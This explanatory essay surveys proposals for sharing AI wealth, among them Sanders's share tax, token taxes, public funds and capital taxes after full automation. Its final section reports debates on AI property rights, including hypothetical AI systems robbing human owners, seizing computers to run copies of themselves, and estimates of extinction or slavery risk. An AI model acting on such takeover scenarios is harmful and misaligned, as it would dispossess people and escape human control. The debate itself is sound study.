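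Trump took up the idea in June, telling reporters that a public stake would make Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan found no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI companies (*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026). The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). With the same 5% payout, that would be less than $9 a person.

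Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such deals to give the government non-voting shares or a contractual right to some revenue, which this administration or the next could give up without consulting the public. They regard the deals as a form of corruption, in which companies pay Trump to hold off regulation. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests a milder motive, that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Nobody has shown that a company has made such a trade, but one made in private talks would be hard to detect. The government's existing corporate stakes are a poor model for oversight. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that they have none of the supervision Congress attached to the 2008 bank rescue, which had its own inspector general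 and an oversight panel.

A third approach gives the shares to individuals. A 2025 US law created investment accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track the US stock market. If the deposit grew 5% a year above inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 in today's money after 18 years. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* cites a Semafor report that senior officials discussed adding AI shares to these accounts. Each child would own the shares, but later children could miss out, as with Britain's Child Trust Fund. A child born in 2029 gets no deposit unless Congress extends the scheme.

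Britain launched a £500 million state fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups and reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. The fund amounts to about £7 per resident and is intended as industrial policy rather than as a source of income for the public.

| Plan | Who owns the shares | Who votes them | Who is paid | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Federal trust fund | Seven-member commission | People in the US, as Congress decides | In committee since 18 June 2026 |
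| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Public fund | Undecided, possibly nobody | Every citizen | Proposal, with talk of 5% stakes |
| Trump's partnerships | Federal government | Depends on each deal | Undecided | No details published by July 2026 |
| US children's accounts | Each child | Managers of the index funds | The account holder, normally from 18 | In law, without donated AI shares |
| British venture fund | British state | The fund | Nobody directly | Launched in 2026 |

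### Whether the courts would allow the tax

The US constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. Somin thinks the bill plainly breaks this rule. He argues that calling the transfer a tax makes no difference, because otherwise Congress could take half of someone's house by demanding a tax payable in rooms. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken property by requiring a landlord to give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. Ownership also includes control, and transferring it is a stated aim of the bill.

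Bearer-Friend and Polcz also cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back into Chesapeake Bay so that new oysters could grow on them. They argue that company shares are just as ordinary an article of commerce. The case shows that a tax need not be paid in cash. However, paying in shells did not give Maryland a say in running the oyster businesses, while paying in shares would give a government commission half the votes in an AI company.

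A court could also object to how the tax falls on different states. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population, as Brooks and Gamage explain in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*. If the tax counted as direct, a state with 1% of the population would owe 1% of the revenue, or $70 billion, even if it had no AI companies. Sanders's bill describes the tax as an excise on AI activity, probably to avoid this rule. Brooks and Gamage think it is uncertain how the Supreme Court would treat taxes on wealth.

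If the government lost the property case and had to borrow $7 trillion at 4% to pay for the shares, interest would cost $280 billion a year. That would use up most of the $350 billion payout, leaving $70 billion. The voluntary deals carry less legal risk, though Somin expects legal challenges to them too.

### The president and the commission

Under the bill, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The court voted six to three to overrule a 1935 precedent and held that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who can therefore remove them at will (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the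 Fed's Independence*).

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe Sanders's commission as modelled on the Federal Reserve, but it may still not qualify for the exception. The exception rests on a long tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians, going back to the first national banks, and no such tradition exists for voting shares in AI companies.

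Justice Barrett, quoted by Talking Points Memo, gave the test in *Slaughter* as whether an agency carries out "a congressional mandate against private parties". A commission that votes for Congress's goals over the objections of private shareholders looks very close to doing that, though Sanders's supporters could argue that it would act as a shareholder, not as a regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes similar removal protections at dozens of other agencies as on "precarious legal footing".

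If the protection failed, a president could dismiss any commissioner who voted against his wishes, and the others would know it. He would have great influence over half the votes in every large American AI company. He might use it to cut off a rival's campaign from AI tools or to obtain surveillance systems that the companies had refused to build. Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want Trump to control the industry. The lists from Congress would limit whom a president could appoint, but much less if his party led both chambers. The bill also gives all seven members unstaggered five-year terms, so the first seven terms would end at about the same time.

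### How the stake could be lost

Congress could repeal the law by an ordinary vote, and the other shareholders would have a strong reason to press for it. If Congress cancelled the fund's shares, the other shareholders would again own the whole of each company, a gain of $7 trillion. The 342 million people receiving payments would each lose about $1,000 a year. Like Alaska's dividend, a payment of that size may be too small to win defenders as determined as Social Security's. But the Sanders plan would at least start paying quickly, whereas Sweden's wage-earner funds would have needed decades to build up majority stakes.

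Congress could divert the fund's money more easily than it could repeal the law. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year, but no money would go out until Congress voted for it. Since 2017, Alaska's legislature has used a similar yearly vote to cut the state's dividend. Congress could even divert the money while following the law's rules on how to use it, by spending the $350 billion on health care that it already pays for and then cutting income tax by the same amount. Most of the benefit of the tax cut would go to people with high incomes, but the fund's accounts would show only spending on health.

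A later Congress could also exclude immigrants from the payments without changing the fund. The bill refers to payments to "the American people" in one phrase, which could mean only citizens, and to "every man, woman and child in the United States" in the next, which includes immigrants. Congress could choose the narrower group in a spending bill. People in other countries would receive nothing in either case, even if American AI had replaced their jobs.

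The bill offers unusually strong protection against dilution. A start-up that grew past $200 million in AI revenue would also have to give the fund half its shares, so the fund would own part of future leading AI companies. The main gap is that much automation rent may go to companies that use AI instead of those that sell it. If competition kept AI cheap, a bank that replaced 10,000 clerks with it could keep most of the savings, and the fund would own no shares in the bank.

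### When a company issues new shares

A public fund can lose most of its stake without selling anything. Suppose a fund owns half of a company, and the number of shares grows by 3% a year after subtracting any that the company buys back. If the fund gets none of the new shares, its stake after 50 years is

50% ÷ 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 11%

Issuing new shares reduces the fund's percentage of a company but need not reduce the value of its holding. For example, a company might be worth $100 billion and have 100 million shares, half of them in the fund. If it sells 3 million new shares at the fair price of $1,000 each, it receives $3 billion and is then worth $103 billion. The fund's share of the equity and votes falls to 48.5%, but its holding is still worth $50 billion.

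If the company sold the new shares to its managers for $500 each, it would receive only $1.5 billion. Each share would then be worth about $985, and the fund would have lost more than $700 million to the managers. Some Russian shareholders lost value this way. Shares given to employees fall between these cases, because the company may save as much in wages as the shares are worth.

Sanders's bill prevents both kinds of loss by also taxing later share issues. For every share a company sells to an investor or gives to an employee, it must give the fund another share, which keeps the fund's stake at 50%.

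This protection is expensive for companies that need to raise money. Suppose the same $100 billion company wants $3 billion from a new investor. Afterwards it is worth $103 billion, and the fund's half is worth $51.5 billion. The investor needs shares worth $3 billion, which leaves the old private shareholders with $48.5 billion, $1.5 billion less than the $50 billion they had before. They would break even only if the company turned the $3 billion into something worth $6 billion.

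A profitable company like Microsoft could avoid the problem by borrowing or by reinvesting its profits, because the fund would bear half the cost, but a young company with no profits usually has to sell shares. A better rule would let the fund's percentage fall when outsiders pay a fair price, or let the fund buy enough shares at that price to keep its stake. The company would owe the fund free shares only when it issued shares cheaply to insiders.

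### Investment, relocation and regulation

The tax on existing shares would discourage investment less than the tax on new ones, since the companies have already built what they own. But this holds only if investors believe that Congress will not take more later. This is the commitment problem in reverse, with shareholders in the position of the king's lenders. Under the $200 million threshold, a company with AI revenue of $199 million would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe half its shares, so a founder near the threshold would have a strong reason to keep the company from growing. A rate that rose gradually with revenue would remove much of this incentive.

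Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that AI companies would move abroad. The bill addresses the simplest way to do this, where a foreign company takes over an American one but the same people still own it. US tax law would generally still treat that company as American. Data centres are also hard to move. But the tax rule has an exception for groups with substantial business in the foreign country, and it could not stop researchers from leaving to start a new company in London or Toronto. The United States could tax such a company's American business in cash, but it would struggle to make a foreign company issue shares to the US Treasury.

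The objection about regulation applies to small voluntary stakes as well as to Sanders's 50%. A government that owns part of an AI company makes money when the company grows, which, according to Axios, would suit Trump's preference for light regulation. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that the government would have a reason to make sure these companies never fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget.

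Voters would have the same conflict of interest. If a safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. Opponents of the law could cite that loss in their advertisements. Sanders could reply that the government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits and still regulates them, and that the commission's directors would have a legal duty to promote public safety. The first reply is stronger, but a payment that people see in their bank accounts would probably affect their votes more than corporate tax does.

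The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* raises a different worry, that having the same owner on every board could help rivals coordinate. American law generally forbids one person to serve as a director of two competing companies, because that person could help them avoid competing. Sanders's bill bans the commission from coordinating rivals, but the commission's directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business would all pursue the same list of goals. If they all voted to delay a risky model, it would be hard to tell whether they had coordinated or had reached the same judgement independently. People who fear a race to build dangerous AI might see such coordination as the plan's main attraction.

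Non-voting shares would avoid much of this difficulty and give a president less power to capture. But the commission would lose the influence over AI that Sanders wants, and it could not vote against managers who issued cheap shares to themselves. The fund would therefore need a separate legal right to block such share issues or be compensated for them.

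## Taxes on AI: the token tax and its alternatives

A government can also take a share of AI income through taxes, without owning any part of the companies. In 2026, several Americans proposed taxing the use of AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists a charge per token proposed by the investor Mark Cuban, a "Token Tax" proposed by the Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow that would pay into a fund for workers, and a 3% levy on revenue from AI models, which Amodei suggested.

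A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, often a short word or part of a longer one. AI companies usually charge software developers per million tokens.

### How a token tax would work

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on the use of an AI model at the point of sale. If a customer's bill is $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company owes the government 10 cents. The company would probably recover some of that through higher prices. Small AI companies and sales to businesses would be exempt, so the tax would apply to a student's chatbot but not to an insurer's claims software.

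The business exemption avoids discouraging companies from investing in AI, but it conflicts with another aim of the proposal: to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. If an insurer replaces 500 claims clerks with AI, it stops paying payroll tax on the clerks and pays no token tax on the software. The government would collect money from the change only through ordinary taxes on profits and sales.

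An AI company knows how many tokens its customers use, and it can save tax by reporting too few. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make cloud companies, whose data centres run the models, check the figures in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If it cannot verify the number, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used similar standard charges to limit tax evasion.
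3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how its system produced the text.

By their own account, only the third stage would work today, and companies would resist it to protect trade secrets. Some models generate "reasoning" tokens that customers never see. The same sentence can also contain different numbers of tokens depending on its language and the company's software. When one firm owns both the model and the data centre, as Google does, it would be checking its own figures.

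The customer's location determines which country collects the tax, so an AI company gains nothing by running its models in a tax haven. Greece or Argentina could raise money from American AI without having an AI industry. Self-hosted models are harder to tax, because anyone with suitable computers can download a free model and run it privately, with no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest creating an international register of advanced chips and using devices to monitor the chips' use, but they present both as research problems.

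### What it could raise

Suppose Americans and American businesses buy 50 quadrillion tokens a year at an average price of $2 per million. These figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

- Total sales: 50 billion lots of a million tokens × $2 = $100 billion
- Revenue from a 10% tax on all sales: $10 billion, or $29 for each of 342 million people
- Revenue if businesses make four-fifths of the purchases and are exempt: $2 billion, or $6 each

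A 10% token tax would need about $3.5 trillion in taxable sales to pay everyone the $1,000 or so that Sanders expects from his share tax.

A fixed charge per token would quickly become too large relative to the price. Wossnig cites the critic Dave Friedman, who estimates that token prices fall roughly 200-fold a year. A charge of 20 cents per million tokens is 10% of a $2 price, but after a 200-fold fall it would be twenty times the price. A percentage tax avoids this problem. It would be close to an ordinary sales tax on AI services, because the tax office would need to know only how much customers paid, not how many tokens they used, and it could use the same collection system.

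### What else a government could tax

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare the main options in *Public finance in the age of AI*. They favour taxing automation rent rather than the normal return on investment, because only a tax on the normal return discourages people from building data centres. According to the paper's Brookings page, Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.

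Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes as long as people do most of the consuming. A permanent consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages plus a one-time tax at that rate on existing wealth. A 25% consumption tax is therefore like a 20% tax on both. A consumption tax does not penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Shareholders pay it as well as workers. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the tax is fair to them only if the government returns enough of the money, for instance through equal payments to everyone.

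| Tax | Tax base | What it discourages | How easily the base moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers | Household spending on AI | Private use of AI | Hard to move, but people can run models themselves |
| Robot tax | Robots or the income they earn | Investment in robots | Hard for robots that serve local customers, easier for factories |
| Compute tax | AI chips and data centres | Building data centres | Easy for new data centres, hard for existing ones |
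| Corporate profit tax | Profit after deductions | Some investment, depending on the deductions | Very easy on paper, through fees paid to a foreign parent company |
| Capital income tax | Dividends, interest and gains | Saving and investment | Easy without international cooperation |
| Wealth tax | Residents' assets | Saving, and living in the country | Fairly easy, and it misses foreign owners |
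| Levy on AI revenue | All AI sales in the country | Selling and using AI | Hard, though companies can record sales elsewhere |
| Consumption tax | All household spending | Paid work, and buying services instead of doing them at home | Hard |

Another weakness of a compute tax is that if engineers halve the computing needed to write a page, the company pays half the tax, although the AI replaces just as much human work. Besides raising money, a robot tax could encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood expect this benefit to disappear once human work has lost most of its value.

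A tax on rent looks ideal, provided the government can distinguish rent from compensation for risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion developing AI. Nine fail and one earns $110 billion. Together, their investors have put in $100 billion and received $110 billion, a modest return of 10%. A 50% tax on the winner's $100 billion profit would leave investors with only $60 billion of the $100 billion they put in, and few would invest again.

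A cash-flow tax solves this in theory. The government refunds half of what each company spends and takes half of what it earns, so investors put in $50 billion, get back $55 billion, and still earn 10%. But voters may not accept sending $45 billion to nine failed AI companies.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn. Little of that income would reach human consumers, so the government would have to tax the capital itself, deciding how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. If people are less willing to wait for higher consumption, the best rate rises to 11% in one example.

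In that example, AI capital grows by 20% a year without the tax, by about 15% with a 4% tax, and by about 7% with an 11% tax. The higher rate gives people more than twice as much at first, but the lower rate gives them more after about fourteen years. Both calculations assume that a government can still collect taxes from AI systems that control most of the economy.

### Two models that disagree about where the money goes

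*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models production as needing both hardware, such as chips and robots, and instructions, which people or AI software can provide. In the model, once AI can do every essential task, instructions become abundant and hardware limits production. Hardware owners then receive nearly all income, and the share going to AI software falls towards zero.

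A token tax therefore reduces inequality only temporarily, because it falls on software. The model gives no numerical forecast, but suppose software's share of national income fell from 10% to 1% while hardware's rose from 40% to 90%. Revenue from a 20% tax on software income would fall from 2% of national income to 0.2%, while revenue from the same tax on hardware income would rise from 8% to 18%. Giving everyone a share of the hardware would also have a lasting effect, provided people could not sell it.

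The paper also discusses a proposal for governments to auction permits to build chips and robots, then pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find the permits harder to avoid than a tax, since they would have to pay before building anything.

Wossnig reaches almost the opposite conclusion about hardware. His simulation has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and AI and robots take over nearly all tasks on a schedule he sets in advance. In the main case, a country like Britain buys AI from foreign companies that charge well above cost. He sets this markup at a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13% of national output. The money leaves the country as a licence fee, which domestic companies deduct from their taxable profits. Competition drives the return on ordinary machines close to zero.

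| Policy | Revenue (% of output) | Government net worth (years of output) | Wealth Gini | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.544 | 69% |
| 15% robot tax | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.540 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid to residents | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.506 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0.531 | 48% |

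Corporate tax raises almost nothing in this economy, and the robot tax does not cover the licence fees. A wealth tax cannot be collected from the foreign owners, though it would work in the United States, where many of them live.

The two models differ on what will stay scarce. If a few companies keep their lead, their AI models will earn the rent, as Wossnig assumes. If free AI models catch up, the markup and the revenue from taxing it will disappear, and scarce chips and robots may earn the rent instead. Wossnig notes that Chinese companies already give away their strongest models. A government that cannot predict the outcome would be safer taxing both AI sales and the rent on hardware than only one of them.

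Several of Wossnig's results depend heavily on numbers he chose:

- **Foreign ownership.** It reaches about 70% if AI companies reinvest all their British income in Britain, and zero if they take it all home as goods.
- **The size of the rent.** Raising or lowering the markup does not change which taxes work best. But if the markup and AI's share of the economy both grow with automation, the rent approaches half of output.
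- **Unemployment.** It varies by more than 20 percentage points, depending on how far automation causes job losses instead of lower wages.
- **The cost of the tax.** If AI companies offer less AI when taxed, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. Revenue still rises as the levy goes up to 40%, but Wossnig limits how much damage the tax can do in each period, so a real levy might reach its peak sooner.
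- **Tax avoidance.** Moving servers abroad does not reduce revenue from the AI levy. Recording the licence income in a tax haven does, and cuts the revenue from a wider set of taxes from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

### Paying people now or building a fund

Wossnig's table also shows a choice between paying citizens now and building a public fund. Paying the revenue from the tax on licence fees straight to residents gives the lowest inequality but adds nothing to public savings. Saving the revenue from the AI levy raises the government's net worth to 2.8 years of output but barely reduces inequality. Wossnig considers this a political choice that his model cannot settle.

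The comparison does not isolate the effect of spending the money differently, because the two policies also use different taxes. A large fund might also earn very little in this model. The return on domestic shares is slightly below zero once the economy is automated, because the surplus goes to foreign AI companies. A British fund would need to own shares in those companies, as Norway's does, to receive much income.

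Whether to pay out the revenue or save it matters more if the tax might not last. Suppose a country collects 4% of output a year from AI for fifteen years and then repeals the tax. If it has paid the money out, the payments stop. If it has saved the money and earned a return 3 percentage points above economic growth, it has a fund worth 74% of output, which can pay 2.2% of output a year indefinitely. But people would get nothing for the first fifteen years, and it would take another 27 years for them to receive as much as direct payments would have given them. Many would die before then, and families who lost their wages in the first year would need the money immediately.

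### Taxing or owning

A 20% tax on a company's profits and a 20% stake in the company can bring in similar amounts, but a government can give up the tax more easily than the stake. Parliament can cut the tax in any budget, and the public gets nothing in return. To give up the stake, the government has to sell the shares or give them away. A sale at a fair price leaves the public with the proceeds, though a later government can spend them.

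A tax also needs constant enforcement against companies that can afford excellent lawyers. According to *Redistributive Policies*, owners would have a reason to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. They could succeed without winning a vote to abolish the basic income.

Foreign governments may also object to a tax. Wossnig reports that after the United States threatened tariffs on countries that tax digital services, Canada repealed its tax, India dropped a similar levy and Italy agreed to reform its own. These taxes fell largely on American technology companies, as a token tax probably would. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce the tax together, since the European Union is harder to pressure than a single country. A fund that buys American shares at the market price gives the United States much less reason to retaliate.

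The main advantage of a tax over a fund invested in today's leading AI companies is that a tax automatically covers companies founded later. The fund could partly make up for this by buying shares in new companies as they list on the stock market, but it would have to pay a price that already reflects their expected profits.

Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as a form of insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but wages still provide tax revenue. If AI replaces most workers, income tax revenue collapses just as the shares become valuable.

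A country could also use a tax to build up a public fund. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fund that would receive part of an automation levy, along with stakes of 1% to 5% in companies that get major public grants or contracts. The levy requires working out how much of each task's value came from people, software, robots and data, and companies could keep disputing the results. A simple tax on AI sales could pay for the same fund.

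### Whether the tax has to come first

Irwin and colleagues call for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, but this combines the incentive to tax AI with the incentive to share the revenue. A government that no longer needed its people would still want money, so it would still have reason to tax AI, but it might have no reason to share the revenue. The payment to citizens is therefore more urgent than the tax. An early token tax without such a payment could make matters worse by giving the government an income that does not depend on its people, as oil has done in some countries.

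History gives some reason for patience. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the welfare state, modern income tax and value added tax all followed major economic changes, sometimes belatedly. But governments depended on workers when they introduced these reforms, and may not next time. Delay also does economic harm. In Wossnig's simulations, the later a wealth tax begins, the more unequal the country ends up, and each further delay does more damage than the last.

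However, an early tax on AI profits may not raise enough to compensate displaced workers fully. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models an economy in which one company controls AI. At first, the company's profits grow more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so the government also has to tax people whose wages AI raises, such as machine-learning engineers. Later, a tax on the company's profits is enough.

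Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing in the tax once AI profits become very large. A law passed now could include that trigger, but until it took effect, companies would have a reason to lobby against it and nobody would receive money from it. OpenAI removed its profit cap before the cap had taken effect. A better law would pay everyone a small amount from the first year and raise the tax automatically as the labour share fell. Legislators would have to vote to stop the increase, whereas Alaska's legislators could shrink the state's dividend by not funding it in full.

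## Living from private capital after full automation

A family with enough shares could live on its investments without a token tax, a public fund or a citizens' dividend. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (Overcoming Bias) that modest savings today could support many of a person's descendants if property rights remain secure. On this view, people need no new institution to share the gains of automation, because they can already buy shares in the companies that own the machines.

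People can live from private capital after full automation only if they own enough of it before their wages disappear, and if courts and police continue to protect it afterwards. Many people have no investments, so high returns would not help them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022.

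### Why wages stop holding inequality back

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, think he was wrong about the past, but that inequality probably will grow this way in the future.

Capital has so far needed workers. If a workshop has ten workers and ten hammers, an eleventh hammer adds little because no one is free to use it, but it makes an eleventh worker more valuable. So when rich people invest heavily, they lower the return on their own capital and raise wages. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40% for most of the period on record.

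If robots can swing hammers, owners can add robots and hammers together, so returns on capital need not fall and employers no longer have to compete for workers. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel define full automation as the point at which machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. Some people might still work, but production would not depend on them.

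After full automation, incomes would depend on who owns capital, especially companies. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Much of the poorer half's wealth is in houses, which do not produce chips, robots or energy. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are also private and closed to small investors. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

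Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by importing machines and giving them to workers whose labour was cheap and poorly used. If the machines need no workers, a country with little capital has much less to offer investors.

### Two savers over fifty years

Suppose Ruth and Omar each have $100,000. Ruth reinvests all her returns and Omar spends half of his. If the yearly return is r, after n years Ruth has 100,000 × (1 + r)ⁿ and Omar has 100,000 × (1 + r/2)ⁿ. After 50 years:

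| Yearly return | Ruth | Omar | Ruth's wealth divided by Omar's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.15 million | $344,000 | 3.3 |
| 10% | $11.7 million | $1.15 million | 10 |
| 20% | $910 million | $11.7 million | 78 |

Trammell and Patel expect returns after full automation to be many times higher than 5%, so the bottom row may be closer to what they have in mind. In that row, Omar can spend more than $1 million a year by the end. But Ruth could outbid him for any house or land they both wanted, and she could spend far more on politics.

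Once wages are gone, people have to live on their capital, and only those with much more than they need can reinvest most of their returns. Suppose everyone spends $50,000 a year and capital earns 5%. Someone with $1 million earns exactly enough and never gets richer. Someone with $900,000 runs out of money after about 47 years. Someone with $10 million has $104 million after 50 years, despite spending the same amount as the others. Much of the saving that looks like patience is therefore the result of starting with more capital.

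At a 20% return, $250,000 would be enough to live on, so high returns would let many middle-class families live off their capital, but would also widen the gap between them and richer families. A family that lost its capital would have no wages to rebuild it with. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending too fast. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* compares the result to a feudal society, in which people owed their rank to what an ancestor had done.

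### Taxes on capital, and where it would go

Trammell and Patel think a steep, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, and that private saving would not solve the problem. They accept that the tax would do more economic harm than it does today, because in an economy that grows by adding machines, less saving means permanently slower growth.

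One proposal would tax large inheritances most heavily and top up small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving. A tax on land and other natural resources would not drive anything abroad, but these resources account for only about 5% of world income. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue returned equally to everyone, would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

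They also consider making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, and limiting how much poor people can spend so that they do not use up the capital they live on. The spending limit would have much the same purpose as the ban on selling Alaska Native shares.

A country that was alone in taxing capital would quickly lose it. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country then has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after most of a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they would not need a skilled local workforce. Trammell and Patel therefore want a global tax, but they admit that a tax haven might grow so large that other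 countries could not safely punish it.

### What economists dispute

The economist Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that the labour share could fall a long way without reaching zero. It reaches zero only if machines can perfectly replace people in every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour income for ever. Capital can keep growing only if investors always earn enough to make saving worthwhile, however many machines already exist. A shortage of land or energy could lower returns, and so could technical progress, because each new generation of machines makes the last one obsolete.

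Suppose an AI chip earns 40% of its price each year and loses 30% of its value, roughly the rate that Trammell and Patel cite. Its owner makes a 10% return. If investors buy so many chips that yearly earnings fall to 34%, the return falls to 4%. Albrecht assumes that savers want a return of about 3% to 5%, so they might stop adding chips at that point, while workers still earned a noticeable share of national income.

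This is a good objection to the claim that inequality must grow without limit, but it is less reassuring about wages. If the labour share fell from 60% and settled at 10%, workers would have less than before unless output grew at least sixfold. Lower returns would also make it harder to live from capital. At a 4% return, a family that spends $50,000 a year would need $1.25 million.

Albrecht also warns that taxing capital too early would hurt workers. As long as people and machines work together, a tax that leads to fewer machines lowers what each worker can produce and earn. Trammell and Patel designed their tax for a time when this effect no longer matters, so a government would have to judge when that time has come. Until then, a tax limited to automation rent would do less damage.

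Other critics question the premises of the whole discussion. Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economists who write about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts one of these assumptions, that AI could come to dominate everything while property law stayed as it is.

### Why AI systems might respect human property

Assadi defends something close to that assumption in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Alaskans own property worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the US constitution and take it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that people everywhere would no longer feel their property was safe, so they would work and invest less. When the Bolsheviks seized land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80%, though Russia was also fighting a civil war.

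Assadi proposes letting advanced AI systems earn wages, make contracts and own shares or land, so that they would have something to lose. If a group of them robbed humans, the others would have reason to think they might be next. Humans would not need to be useful for this to work, because the AI systems would be defending the rule against theft for their own sake. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies, and so has an interest in AI development continuing.

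In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Daniel Filan objected that AI systems could single out owners who no longer produce anything and rob only them. Assadi answered that today's useful AI will be obsolete when better models arrive, so it would not want unproductive owners to be robbed. Even a model that never expected to become obsolete might depend on weaker ones, which could refuse to work or ask for higher wages.

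This answer holds only if progress continues and older models are not upgraded to keep up. An AI system that engineers can keep upgrading may never expect to share the humans' position. Filan pointed out that AI systems also have more to gain from conquest than people do, because they can run copies of themselves on the computers they seize. Assadi replied that the victims could destroy their computers first.

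A single breach could also lead to others. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would try is 63%. The others might stop it to protect their own property, but if a large theft succeeded, everyone would have less reason to keep to the rule. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or slavery at 5% to 10% under the proposal, and about twice that without it. Part of the remaining risk is that a single AI could quickly become far more capable than all others and not need anyone's trust.

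Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar proposal through trade. In their model, humans and AI systems can attack or leave each other alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than if both had held back.

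Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model, each side earns 3 points per trade, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their workings private, because those rights could quickly make them so powerful that they no longer need to trade.

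The calculation assumes that both sides value distant trades as much as immediate ones. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, and attacking is worth more. Frequent trade makes trading worth more than attacking, because with a thousand trades a year and a discount of 5% a year, the series is worth nearly 60,000 points. The numbers are illustrative, but peace in this model depends on a large and steady volume of trade.

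People who live entirely from capital may have little to offer in trade. Salib and Goldstein hope that human work keeps some value through comparative advantage, which means being the cheaper choice for a task once everyone's alternatives are counted. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in earnings, so it is cheaper to pay an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use every chip for more valuable work.

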